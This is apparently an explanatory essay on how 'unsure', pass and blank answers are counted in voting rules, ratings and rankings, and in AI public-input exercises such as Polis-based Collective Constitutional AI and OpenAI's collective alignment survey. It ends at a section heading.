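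Poorer people say "don't know" more often partly because they lack information, but Laurison (2015) argues in *The Willingness to State an Opinion* that income also affects whether people feel entitled to have political opinions. Even a question that requires no policy knowledge draws many non-answers. When people were asked over sixty years to name the most important problem, about 11% of answers were "don't know" or "no opinion", according to an article published by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2023). About as many named health care, civil rights and social welfare combined.

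The same could easily happen in a consultation about AI. Someone who thinks chatbots are a matter for experts may say "don't know" when asked how a chatbot should talk to her children, even though she has strong views on how people should talk to them. Removing that option would not necessarily capture those views. If she guesses, her answer pulls her group's result toward an even split, which an analyst may mistake for real disagreement.

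### Recording the reason

A better form would keep the way out but ask people why they are taking it. Five options would cover most of the reasons.

| Option | What it records | Possible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | She would accept either response | Move on |
| Cannot compare | Each response is better in some way, and she cannot weigh one advantage against the other | Ask which considerations matter to her |
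| Not sure | She has not made up her mind | Ask whether she leans either way, and store the leaning separately |
| Need more information | A missing fact prevents her from answering | Supply the fact and ask again |
| Decline to answer | She does not want to make this choice | Let her explain, if she wishes |

When people compare AI responses, the first option also needs a counterpart for two responses that are equally bad, because a developer would want to know if people found both unacceptable.

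The model in Flanigan and Si shows how the first two options differ. It adds up the weight of a person's reasons for each of two responses. If the total for both is below a threshold, she is indifferent. If the total is above that threshold but the difference between the two sides, as a proportion of the total, is below a second threshold, she is in conflict. Suppose both thresholds are 0.25. Reasons worth 0.05 on one side and 0.04 on the other total 0.09, so she is indifferent. Reasons worth 0.45 and 0.44 total 0.89, so she is in conflict. The difference is 0.01 in both cases, so a form that records only the difference would treat them alike.

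In Flanigan and Si's simulations, a single "undecided" option did almost as well as two, which supports using a simpler form. When the artificial respondents were moderately indecisive, either version needed only about 25 questions to estimate their priorities closely. But the algorithm chose each question for how much it would reveal, and the researchers note that the benefit might be smaller with randomly chosen questions. Their result also concerns only how fast an algorithm learns someone's priorities. It doesn't cover people who lack information or refuse to choose, and someone who needs a fact needs a different follow-up from someone who objects to the question.

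The main objection to a longer list is that people may not be able to tell the options apart. Some may also press "equally good" because it is less embarrassing than admitting that they don't know. A follow-up question could avoid some of this difficulty. The form could use the small-improvement test, making one reply slightly better and asking the evaluator to choose again, instead of asking her whether the two replies are equal or incomparable. Asking which way she leans would also be useful, since most people who chose a coin flip in the kidney experiment seem to have had a leaning.

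Extra questions take time and aren't worth asking for every comparison. Wang notes that picking arbitrarily between incomparable options seems fine when choosing a holiday destination but not when making a grave decision. A developer could use a single "undecided" button for most comparisons and ask for reasons only when the stakes are high or many people press it.

An experiment could test whether people can use the full list reliably, which is still an open question. Researchers could randomly give people either one opt-out option or five, then repeat the questions a week later. If people use the labels as intended, supplying the missing fact should help those who chose "need more information" much more than those who chose "cannot compare". People who chose "equally good" should come to prefer one response when it is made slightly better. If people behave alike whichever option they chose,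 the extra options are not worth including.

Even reliable options for not answering would not help someone whose view is about the overall pattern of decisions, like the aunt who wanted her niece and Ben to get one scholarship each. Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly for their priorities, in their own words and through structured questions, and then using those priorities to interpret their comparisons. The aunt could then say that she wants an even split.

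## Should a declared non-answer be dropped or counted as neutral?

A person who presses "unsure", or says that either outcome is fine with her, has taken part, so the analyst has to decide how to treat her answer. The analyst can drop it from that question's total or count it as neutral, adding half a vote to each side. On a single yes-or-no question under simple majority, the two methods always produce the same winner. They can give different results when the rule sets a higher threshold, when several proposals compete, or when people give ratings or rankings instead of votes.

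### Zeros in May's theorem

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, allowed for people who don't pick a side, though some statements of May's theorem cover only groups in which everyone does. In the coding that Hansen (2009) sets out in *Kenneth O. May*, 0 stands for an indifferent person or a tied group decision. Even with indifferent people in the group, simple majority is the only rule that works for every combination of votes, treats voters alike, treats the options alike and responds positively. Responding positively means that if an option is winning or tied and someone moves toward it, it wins outright. Going from "against" to "indifferent" counts as moving toward an option, as *Formalizing May's Theorem* (2022) spells out.

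*An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) sketches a short proof. Suppose that 5 people favour X, 3 favour Y and 2 are indifferent, and that some rule lets Y win or tie. If two of X's supporters switch to Y, then Y must win outright, because it was already at least level. But the new vote is the old one with the options swapped, so X, which now has 3 supporters, must win or tie as Y did before. This contradicts Y winning outright. The two indifferent people never move, and the argument would also work with 2,000 of them.

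The arithmetic is even shorter. With a people agreeing, b disagreeing and u giving no answer either way, a proposal passes if:

non-answers dropped: a / (a + b) > 1/2

non-answers halved: (a + u/2) / (a + b + u) > 1/2

Both conditions reduce to a > b, so u makes no difference to the result.

### Higher thresholds

Suppose a proposal needs two-thirds agreement to pass, and 54 people agree, 26 disagree and 20 are unsure. Dropping the unsure responses gives 54 of 80, or 67.5%, and the proposal passes. Counting each one as half an agreement gives 64 of 100, or 64%, and it fails.

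Under the half-vote method, the requirement is a > 2b + u/2. Four unsure people therefore count against the proposal as much as one opponent, although each half-vote is supposed to help both sides equally. Half a vote is neutral only when the threshold is also a half. An analyst who wants "unsure" answers to have no effect on a supermajority vote should drop those answers.

The analyst could also set the threshold on the lead instead of the percentage. The economist Llamazares studied rules under which an option wins if it is ahead by more than a fixed number of votes. Here the lead is 28 whether the analyst drops the unsure answers or counts each as half a vote for each side, so the result is the same. The drawback is that a lead of 28 means much more among 80 people than among 8,000.

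### A majority of what?

When the US Senate voted on what became the Twelfth Amendment, 22 of its 34 members voted for it, 10 voted against, and the other two have no recorded vote. The 22 votes were 69% of the votes cast but only 65% of the membership, and the Constitution's two-thirds requirement did not specify which total it applied to. Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, uses the case to argue that a voting rule is incomplete until it names both the fraction and the total to which the fraction applies. Another of his examples shows that the total can matter more than the fraction. If 40 members of a 100-member body vote yes, 20 vote no and 40 abstain or stay away, the proposal passes under a two-thirds rule that counts only votes cast, but fails under an absolute majority rule, which requires yes votes from more than half of all members.

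*Majorities with a quorum* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2010) separates people who abstain from people who stay at home, which gives four kinds of majority. The table applies them to a 100-member body in which 42 vote yes, 30 vote no, 18 abstain and 10 stay at home.

| Majority of | Effect of abstaining | Effect of staying home | Yes share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes cast (simple majority) | None | None | 42 of 72 (58%) | Passes |
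| Members present | Same as a no | None | 42 of 90 (47%) | Fails |
| Members who do not abstain | None | Same as a no | 42 of 82 (51%) | Passes |
| All members (absolute majority) | Same as a no | Same as a no | 42 of 100 (42%) | Fails |

Sweden's parliament used the first rule and Finland's the second. Laruelle and Valenciano knew of no parliament that used the third, but they think it makes sense if the people who abstain are the indifferent ones, since the proposal then needs a majority of everyone else. They also point out that an indifferent member has no way to be neutral under an absolute majority. This is a serious defect if the form offered her a neutral answer and she chose it, because the count then contradicts her answer.

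Vermeule nevertheless defends absolute majorities. They stop a minority from passing a measure while much of the majority is away, and they make change harder without openly giving up majority rule. They also let a member help defeat a bill by abstaining, without publicly opposing it. Jeremy Bentham condemned this evasion, but Vermeule thinks it can be useful when a legislator fears offending a narrow interest group. These arguments fit legislatures better than surveys. An anonymous respondent does not need to hide her opposition, and she has no party whose absent members the rule could protect.

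Dougherty and Edward (2010), in *The Properties of Simple Vs. Absolute Majority Rule*, compared the two rules mathematically on five criteria, including expected gain to the group. Simple majority did better on four of the five under most conditions when people voted sincerely, but the two rules performed much more alike when people voted strategically.

### Comparing several proposals

A public consultation usually has to choose among many proposals, some of which draw far more non-answers than others. Suppose 100 people see all three of these:

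| Proposal | Agree | Disagree | Unsure | Support if unsure answers drop out | Support if they count as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 75% | 70% |
| B | 36 | 4 | 60 | 90% | 66% |
| C | 3 | 0 | 97 | 100% | 51.5% |

Dropping the unsure answers ranks C first and A last, while counting each as half a vote reverses that order. The half-vote score is 50% plus half the proposal's net lead (supporters minus opponents) as a percentage of everyone who saw it, so a proposal scores well only if a large share of those people support it. If unsure answers are dropped, a proposal with three supporters gets a perfect score even when everyone else who saw it was unsure.

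Half votes also give each participant the same weight on every proposal. If unsure answers are dropped instead, one supporter of C provides a third of its total, while one supporter of A provides an eightieth. But there is a case for dropping them and giving B its 90%. If B is a technical proposal about, say, how a chatbot should handle drug interactions, the 60 unsure people may have been content to leave the decision to those who knew the subject. Counting each of them as half a vote would then lower B's score because they deferred to others. It also assumes that they would split evenly, which the coin-flippers in the kidney experiments apparently would not have done.

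The two methods give the same ranking if every proposal has the same number of unsure answers, because both then rank by the number who agree. If an organiser finds that confusing wording caused most of the "unsure" answers on one proposal, they could therefore rewrite the proposal and ask again.

### Blanks in ratings

Three common ways to handle a blank rating can each produce a different winner. Suppose ten evaluators rate three chatbot replies from 0 to 10. All ten give P a 6. Six give Q an 8, and the other four leave it blank. Two give R a 9, and the other eight leave it blank.

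| Treatment of a blank | P | Q | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the average | 6.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 | R |
| Midpoint (5) | 6.0 | 6.8 | 5.8 | Q |
| Lowest score (0) | 6.0 | 4.8 | 1.8 | P |

Leaving blanks out arguably best respects what the evaluator said. RangeVoting.org, a website about elections decided by average rating, takes this view in *Blanks (Xs)*. In its example, three of five voters rate a candidate 9, 15 and 72 and the other two leave her blank, so her average is 96 ÷ 3 = 32. The two blanks leave the average unchanged, as two ratings of 32 would.

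*Why the "quorum rule"*, on the same site, acknowledges that under a plain average, an unknown write-in candidate with one enthusiastic supporter would always win. The site's preferred system therefore also requires a minimum level of response. STAR Voting, in which voters score candidates and the two with the highest totals go to a runoff, counts a blank as zero instead. Its advocates argue that this keeps little-known candidates with a few strong supporters from gaining an unfair advantage.

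Counting a blank as the lowest score is easier to defend in an election, where candidates can be expected to make themselves known, than in an evaluation of chatbot replies. An evaluator who leaves a medical answer blank because she is not a doctor would give it the same score as a dangerous one. Counting blanks as the midpoint is less harsh, but it can raise the scores of bad replies too much. If the midpoint is 5, a reply that two people rate 1 and eight leave blank averages 4.2, which is higher than a reply that all ten people rated 4.

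### Rankings that stop early

People who rank options often stop after the first few. The Borda count gives points by position, so it needs a convention for the rest. *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates* (2024) describes three. For someone who lists three of five options, they work as follows:

| Method | First | Second | Third | Each unlisted option | Total |
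|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round up | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Round down | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Averaging takes the points that a complete ranking would have given to the last two places and splits them equally among the unlisted options. This is equivalent to the half vote, because each unlisted option gets half a win against every other unlisted option. Standard fairness conditions do not determine which method is right. *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots* (2020) shows that when everyone lists the same number of options, four such conditions, including equal treatment of voters and of options, allow a family of scoring rules that differ in how many points they give an unlisted option.

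The choice can decide the winner. Suppose 16 people rank options X, Y and Z. Seven list only X, four list only Y, and five rank Z first, Y second and X third.

| Method | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round up | 14 | 13 | 10 | X |
| Average | 16 | 16.5 | 15.5 | Y |
| Round down | 12 | 14 | 15 | Z |

Suppose the seven people who listed only X actually like Y second and Z least. If they had said so, Y would have won under all three methods. If they hide their second choice, their favourite, X, wins under rounding up, Y still wins under averaging, and their least favourite, Z, wins under rounding down.

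Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, note that rounding up encourages people to list only one option, which could turn the election into a contest of first choices. Rounding down never rewards a shorter list, but it penalises people who have no view about the remaining options. A 2021 mayoral election in East Hampton may have had as many as 66 candidates on a ballot, and few voters could have ranked them all without making up the lower rankings. Fox and Bruyns prefer averaging because every ballot then awards the same total number of points, although voters can still sometimes benefit from leaving an option out.

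All three methods place unlisted options below listed ones. That is reasonable if a person has considered every option and named her favourites, but not if she stopped reading after the third.

### When taking part backfires

A counting rule should at least never give someone a result she likes less because she answered sincerely instead of staying away. Social choice theorists call this condition participation. Simple majority rule between two options satisfies it, but several well-known rules for three or more options violate it, and these violations are called no-show paradoxes.

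Alaska's August 2022 special election for the US House, which used instant runoff, is a real case where this could have happened. In Fox and Bruyns's figures, Peltola had 75,756 first choices, Palin 59,010 and Begich 53,834. Begich was eliminated, and Peltola beat Palin by 91,244 to 86,175. 34,155 of Palin's voters ranked Begich second and Peltola last. If 6,000 of them had stayed at home, Palin would have dropped to 53,010 and been eliminated first, and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 81,989 to 79,434, a result those 6,000 people would have preferred.

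The problem is not confined to runoffs. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option head to head, and many theorists think a rule should always elect one if it exists. Moulin (1988), in *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox*, proved that with four or more options and at least 25 voters, no such rule can satisfy participation. An argument adapted from Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, shows why, starting with ten voters:

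| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, D, C |
| 2 | D, C, A, B |
| 3 | B, D, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B, D |

Swapping A with D and B with C leaves this table the same, so we only need to consider the cases where the rule elects A or B.

1. Two more people arrive, with the ranking A, B, C, D. The winner must still be A or B, or they would have done better to stay away.
2. If A is now the winner, let three people join with the ranking A, C, B, D. A is their favourite, so it must keep winning. But C now beats each of the others by 8 to 7, so the rule has to elect C.
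3. If B is the winner after the first step, let five people join with the ranking B, A, C, D. B must keep winning. But A now beats B and C by 9 to 8 and D by 12 to 5, so the rule has to elect A.

Some voter therefore does worse by voting, whichever option the rule chose at the start. This argument uses up to 17 voters. Brandt and colleagues reduced the number to 12 by letting some voters leave as well as join. They also used a computer to construct a rule that satisfies both principles for four options and up to 11 voters, so 12 is the lowest possible number.

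How often the no-show paradox arises depends on the pattern of opinion. Mohsin (2026), in *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences*, studied voters whose preferences follow a single line, such as from left to right. For such voters, rules that elect the Condorcet winner avoid the paradox. Instant runoff is highly vulnerable to it, especially with many options, and voters at the extremes are the most likely to gain by staying away.

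The Borda count always satisfies participation, because each ballot adds fixed points and gives more of them to the options its author prefers. Adding up ratings also satisfies it if every blank has a fixed value, but averaging only the ratings given does not. In the chatbot example, R averaged 9 and Q averaged 8 when blanks were left out. If an eleventh evaluator gives R a 3, Q a 2 and P a 0, R's average falls further than Q's because R had only two ratings. R ends at 7 and Q at 7.14, so Q wins, although the evaluator preferred R and R would have won if she had left the whole form blank.

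Satisfying the participation condition removes only one reason to abstain. Meir (2025), in *Tyranny of the Minority in Social Choice*, points out that in almost all game-theoretic models of large elections, only a tiny fraction of people vote, even under rules that satisfy the condition. One vote is so unlikely to change the result that even a little effort puts people off.

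## How do public-input exercises for AI count a pass?

Polis treats a pass differently at different stages. When the software sorts people into opinion groups, a pass counts as zero, halfway between agreement and disagreement. When it measures how widely people support a statement, a pass lowers the score by the same amount as a disagreement. Passes also make other participants less likely to see the statement. This matters for AI because Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis scores to choose a chatbot's principles. OpenAI has collected public input through rankings and ratings instead, and has said less about how it counts neutral and missing answers.

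### How Polis forms opinion groups

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Polis software puts votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. The software records agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. This coding is intentional, according to *Votes*, a documentation page from The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis. If a participant never saw a statement, the software fills the gap with the average of the votes the statement received.

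Polis then removes everyone who voted on fewer than seven statements, because they would otherwise clump together in the middle of the results. Small and colleagues call the number seven somewhat arbitrary. In a 2015 conversation about Uber in Taiwan, the cut left 1,238 of nearly 2,000 participants. When a Polis user, CIVITAS-John, asked in *Why is there 109 people voted but only 49 grouped?* where the other 60 people had gone, the reply pointed to the seven-vote minimum. A pass counts as a vote, so Polis keeps someone who passes on seven statements but removes someone who agrees with six and then leaves.

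Next, the software subtracts each statement's average from every entry in its column. If 80 people agree with a statement, 5 disagree and 15 pass, the average is 0.75.

| What the participant did | Entry in the table | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 1 | 0.25 |
| Never saw the statement | 0.75 | 0 |
| Passed | 0 | −0.75 |
| Disagreed | −1 | −1.75 |

Never seeing the statement is now the neutral position, and passing on it looks like mild dissent. On an unpopular statement, passing would look like mild support. A pass is neutral only if the average is zero. (In a picture of a real conversation in The Computational Democracy Project's *Sparse Matrix*, passes and unseen statements are both yellow, although the calculation treats them differently.)

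Polis uses these numbers to draw a two-dimensional map with principal components analysis, a method that finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. A clustering algorithm then divides the people on the map into two to five groups, using whichever number separates them best. People who pass on many popular statements could be grouped together because they pass, even if they share no opinions.

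Filling gaps with averages also pulls people who voted on few statements toward the centre of the map. To correct this, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number she voted on. Someone who voted on 32 of 128 statements ends up twice as far out. This extrapolates from the votes a person has cast to the ones she hasn't. But Polis tends to show the most divisive statements first, so the correction can push people out too far. Small and colleagues describe their handling of missing data as "somewhat ad hoc" and say that more principled methods exist.

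### How Polis scores a statement

Once the groups exist, Polis estimates the probability that a random member of each group agrees with a statement:

estimated agreement = (1 + agrees) / (2 + all votes)

The Computational Democracy Project's *Representative Comments* defines the total as the number of people in the group who cast any vote on the statement, and it lists passing as one of the three possible votes. The total therefore includes people who pass, but not people who never saw the statement. If someone changed her pass to a disagreement, neither number in the formula would change.

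The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in the group has voted, as The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains. They matter less as votes come in. If three people vote and all agree, the estimate is 4/5, or 80%. If 100 people vote and all agree, it is 99%.

A statement's group-aware consensus (also called "group informed consensus" in the documentation) is the product of its estimated agreement rates in all the groups. If estimated agreement is 90% in each of two groups, the score is 0.81. If it is 99% in one and 20% in the other, the score is about 0.20. Multiplying is meant to let even a small group stop a statement from scoring well if its members are united against it. *Community by Design* (2025) calls this goal crucial but describes the formula as "largely ad hoc".

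The formula also lets a group block a statement without opposing it. If most members of a small group pass, the score falls as much as if they had voted against the statement.

### Passing makes a statement harder to find

Polis chooses the next statement for each participant at random, but gives some statements a better chance than others. A statement's chance is proportional to its priority:

priority = [P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

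The formula above estimates P(agree) and P(pass) across all participants. E measures how much the statement helps place people on the map, and N is the number of votes it has received so far. The last factor favours new statements by starting at 9 and falling to 2 after 15 votes.

Passes lower the priority twice, by reducing both the share who agree and the factor 1 − P(pass), and squaring magnifies both effects. Suppose 80 people agree with one statement and 20 disagree, while 60 agree with another, 15 disagree and 25 pass. Among people who took a side, support is 80% in both cases. If E is the same for both, the second statement is about a third as likely to be shown as the first.

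The first few votes matter much more than later ones, and early passes can sharply lower a statement's priority. If E is equal, a statement whose first five voters all pass has 1/1,296 the priority of one whose first five voters all agree, and 1/36 the priority of one whose first five voters all disagree.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* explains that this penalty exists because frequent passing suggests unclear wording, irrelevance or a lack of focus. It also mentions a debate about whether people pass on expert statements because the language is technical. If they do, the software will hide a useful statement about, say, drug interactions from the few participants who could judge it.

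The developers have deliberately kept the meaning of a pass broad. In *An icon for "pass"?*, an online discussion among people who work on Polis, one of them explained that a specific symbol might discourage people from using the button as a catch-all, and that a catch-all keeps the meanings of "agree" and "disagree" clear. Users in a Dutch test were unsure what the third option meant and were not inclined to use it. Another contributor suggested several buttons that would all count as zero. Organisers would then learn why people passed, but the scores would not change.

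### Collective Constitutional AI

In Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues used group-aware consensus to choose which public statements became principles for a language model. Their 1,002 participants matched the US adult population on age, gender, income and geography, but were screened for familiarity with generative AI. The screening may have reduced the number of passes as well as the range of participants, since people new to the subject might have been the most likely to press "Pass / Unsure".

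Participants had to cast at least 30 votes before they could add a statement of their own, which helped reduce duplicates and nonsense. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper's average of 34 votes per person is actually the average per submitted statement.) After the researchers removed duplicate, irrelevant and unusable statements, 275 were left.

The 1,002 participants cast at most 14% of the 275,550 votes possible on the 275 statements. Polis therefore filled in most of the table of votes with averages before sorting the participants into two opinion groups, and every consensus score depended on those groups.

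The researchers chose the cut-off to match the length of the constitution Anthropic was already using, not to set how much agreement a principle should need. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, because a constitution of similar length was less likely to cause trouble in training. The last statement included had a score of about 0.723. Anthropic says the included statements passed a threshold of consensus within both groups. The cut-off guarantees this because the score is the product of the two groups' estimates and neither estimate can exceed 1, so a score of 0.723 requires an estimate of at least 72.3% in each group.

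If both groups agree at the same rate, that rate has to be about 85% to meet the cut-off. A statement that nobody opposes can therefore miss it. For example, if 85 of 100 people in each group agree and the other 15 pass, the score is (86/102)², or 0.71.

Huang and colleagues treated passes differently when they measured polarization. Their index is

polarization = 1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|

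The index is 1, meaning maximum division, when votes split evenly and 0 when they are unanimous. But it would also be 1 for a statement on which everybody passed. The researchers therefore calculated an adjusted version, which multiplies the index by the share of votes that are not passes, because they took passes to show neutrality or indecision. The median was 0.25 before the adjustment and 0.23 after it. If both medians came from the same statement, about 8% of its votes would be passes, which suggests that passing was fairly uncommon.

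The adjustment removes only part of the problem. With 80 people agreeing, 5 disagreeing and 15 passing, the index is 0.25 and the adjusted index is 0.21, but the index among the 85 who took a side is 0.12. So the researchers counted a pass the same as a disagreement when they selected principles, and as a sign of weaker disagreement when they described how divided the public was.

Non-answers also affected the evaluation. Huang and colleagues compared both models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of Americans of different political leanings. The model trained on the public's principles resembled every group 2 to 3 percentage points less than the model trained on Anthropic's did. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, which makes a model's answers look less like people's.

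### A statement near the cut-off

An invented example shows how the choice of denominator can affect the result. In each of two groups, 100 people vote on two statements. The first says that the AI should explain how confident it is, and the second says that it should always be cheerful.

| | Explain confidence | Always be cheerful |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: agree, disagree, pass | 88, 4, 8 | 86, 14, 0 |
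| Group B: agree, disagree, pass | 80, 5, 15 | 86, 14, 0 |
| Score with passes in the denominator | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Score with passes dropped | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Score with each pass as half an agreement | 0.79 | 0.73 |

For the first statement, Polis's own rule gives (89/102) × (81/102), or 0.69, which is below the cut-off of 0.723. Dropping the passes gives (89/94) × (81/87), or 0.88, and counting each pass as half an agreement gives (93/102) × (88.5/102), or 0.79, so the statement would be included under either of these rules.

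In the real exercise, though, the researchers were filling a fixed number of places. A different rule would have raised the scores of many statements at once, and the cut-off would have risen with them, so selection depended on a statement's rank. The statement about cheerfulness ranks above the other under Polis's rule, even though about three times as many people oppose it. Either alternative rule would reverse the order.

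Polis's rule has a reasonable defence. A company that tells the public "you chose these principles" should be able to point to people who actually chose them, and 86 people in each group chose cheerfulness. A vague statement that nobody minds should not rank above one that people want. But the rule does not distinguish vague statements from technical ones, and it gives people who don't understand a principle the same power to block it as people who object to it. An organiser could set two conditions, such as agreement from at least 75% of each group and disagreement from no more than 10%. The statement about confidence would then pass and the one about cheerfulness would fail.

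It is unclear how many real statements would have changed places. The cut-off was close to the median score of 0.70, so quite a few statements probably scored just above or below it. Huang and colleagues did not analyse which statements people tended to pass on, but they published the votes, so other researchers could recalculate the list under each rule.

### Later exercises on Polis

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) later used Polis with smaller communities. In *Community Models*, Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers and people re-entering society after long prison terms each wrote a constitution for a chatbot. CIP included only principles with high group-aware consensus. It explains that strong dissent from one group makes a principle fail, but it does not say how passes, blanks or unseen statements count. If it used the standard formula, each pass would have had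 more effect than in the American exercise, because each person makes up more of a small group. With two groups of ten, a principle scores 0.84 if everyone supports it and 0.69 if one person in each group passes instead.

Having more groups has a similar effect. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a consultation that vTaiwan, a Taiwanese project that involves the public in policy, held on AI regulation. By 17 December 2024, 104 people had voted online, and Polis had divided them into five groups. Suppose each group had 21 people, of whom 18 agreed with a statement and 3 passed. Polis raises 19/23 to the fifth power, which gives 0.38. Without the passes, the score would be 0.77. Scores from conversations with different numbers of groups are therefore not comparable, and a cut-off that suits two groups would be very strict for five.

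### OpenAI's survey

In its collective alignment survey of August 2025, OpenAI asked participants to rank four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts, rather than vote on statements. Participants could rank responses as equal. They could also mark responses as unacceptable, so people who disliked all four could say so.

OpenAI then had a language model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec and found that people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. OpenAI does not say how it counted ties or blanks. Suppose that in 100 comparisons people prefer the response the model ranked higher 72 times, prefer the other one 18 times and call the two equal 10 times. Agreement is 80% if ties are excluded, 77% if each tie counts as half an agreement, and 72% if ties count as no agreement.

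OpenAI encountered a less obvious kind of non-response when it turned the answers into proposed changes to the Model Spec. In one of its two methods, a researcher drafted changes after reading the responses, and a language model judged whether each participant's written explanations supported the idea behind a change, refuted it or did not comment on it. OpenAI gives no rule for counting participants whose explanations did not comment.

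The people in that category explained their rankings of particular responses before anyone drafted the change, and OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with them. Their silence is therefore more like a missing vote on a Polis statement they never saw than a pass. If 12 explanations supported a change, 3 opposed it and 85 did not mention it, support would be 80% among the relevant explanations and 12% among all of them. Neither percentage would measure the views of the 85 people, which OpenAI could have learned by asking them.

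### Ratings that only one person gave

Survey participants also rated criteria for a good response. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published these ratings in *CoVal*, along with a method for turning them into scores. For each prompt, participants saw six criteria, such as presenting both sides of an argument, and rated each from −10 (the model should avoid this) to 10 (it should do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria, but nobody else saw these, so each has only one rating, from its author, who presumably cared about it.

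In the full version of CoVal, a response earns points for each criterion it meets:

points = average rating × fourth root of the number of people who rated the criterion

The researchers chose the fourth root to give more weight to criteria with more ratings, but with diminishing returns. Suppose 16 people review a prompt. One writes in a criterion and rates it 10, and all 16 rate another criterion at an average of 5.

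| Method | Written-in criterion | Criterion that everyone rated |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 10 | 5 |
| Average × fourth root of raters (CoVal) | 10 | 10 |
| Sum of ratings | 10 | 80 |

The plain average treats the author's enthusiasm as representative of everyone. The sum counts the 15 people who never saw her criterion as if they had rated it 0. CoVal's method falls between the two, and here it gives one person's idea as much weight as a criterion with moderate support from the whole group.

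This affects much of the data, because each prompt has 15.4 criteria on average. If everyone who reviewed a prompt saw the same six criteria, more than half of the criteria have a single rating. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version, CoVal-core, which merges similar criteria and keeps up to four compatible ones with the highest average ratings. They warn that CoVal-core often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among the participants. Selecting by average rating could also favor a criterion whose only rating came from a very enthusiastic supporter, unless the merging changes its score.

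A rating of 0 is the closest thing to a neutral answer, and it affects the result. If eight people rate a criterion 10, it is worth 16.8 points, which is the average rating of 10 times the fourth root of the number of raters (1.68). If eight more people rate it 0, the average drops to 5, the fourth root rises to 2, and the criterion is worth 10 points. If those eight people had left the rating blank instead, and the researchers had dropped the blanks, it would still be worth 16.8 points. Hitzig and colleagues do not say how they treated skipped ratings.

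The formula also cannot distinguish indifference from conflict. Sixteen ratings of 0 average 0, and so do eight ratings of 10 and eight of −10. The criterion counts for nothing in both cases, although in the second the model will displease half the group whatever it does. The difference is still visible in the individual ratings in the full dataset.

To test the scores, the researchers asked 982 people to rank new responses. People ranked the higher-scoring response above the other a little over 60% of the time, but this figure excludes pairs they ranked as tied. A tie between two responses with very different scores would therefore not lower the figure, even though it would suggest that the criteria had missed something.

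## What can be guaranteed when each person sees only a few statements?

In Taiwan's consultation on ride-sharing, people submitted 197 comments, and the average participant voted on 10.57 of them, or about 5%. Most of the other votes are missing because the software never showed people the comments. Unlike abstentions, these missing votes are not evidence of anyone's opinion. The organiser can reduce the problem by choosing carefully which comments to show the next person. Researchers have proved that this can produce a fair selection of comments even if no participant votes on most of them, but the proofs require far more participants than real consultations attract.

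### Justified representation

Suppose 51 of 100 participants agree with one set of comments and the other 49 agree with a different set. An organiser who selects the five most popular comments will take all five from the first set. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, address this problem with justified representation, a fairness condition from the theory of electing committees. If n people take part and the organiser selects k comments, the condition is:

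in every group of at least n/k people who all approve some comment, at least one person approves a selected comment

In the example, n/k is 20, so the organiser cannot ignore the 49. The condition is fairly weak, because it requires only one satisfied member in each group. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* that when an organiser is selecting seven comments, two very popular ones might satisfy the condition, leaving the other five unconstrained. A stricter version, balanced justified representation, requires each selected comment to represent about the same number of people.

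The condition depends only on approvals, so passing on a comment has the same effect as disagreeing with it. But people who approve nothing still count towards n. If 40 of the 100 participants pass on everything, a group needs 20 of the remaining 60 to be entitled to a comment. If the organiser leaves those 40 out, a group needs only 12.

### Why fixed questions fail

An organiser could decide before voting starts which comments each participant will see. This has the advantage that no participant can influence what others see. But Halpern and colleagues show that it can require an impractical number of answers. In their simplest example, the organiser has to select two comments, and only three have any support:

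| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 | Comment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of participants | Approve | Do not approve | Do not approve |
| Second half of participants | Do not approve | Approve | Approve |

All three comments have 50% support. Justified representation requires the organiser to select comment 1, because without it half the participants would support neither of the two selected comments. But the organiser can distinguish the three only by asking the same people about at least two of them. If each person sees only one, the comments look identical, and a random choice of two will leave out comment 1 a third of the time.

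The organiser doesn't know in advance which three comments matter, so the questions have to cover a large share of all possible pairs. The 197 comments in Taiwan form 19,306 pairs. If each of the roughly 1,900 participants had voted on 10 or 11 comments chosen at random, only about five people would have voted on both comments in a typical pair.

Longer selections can be harder still. To select six comments, the organiser may need to know how the same people voted on sets of three comments, and most such sets in Taiwan would have had no voter in common. For some longer selections, Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of questions must grow at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of comments. Doubling the number of comments would multiply this minimum by about 2,000. These are worst cases, and real opinions may be much easier to summarise.

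### Choosing the next question

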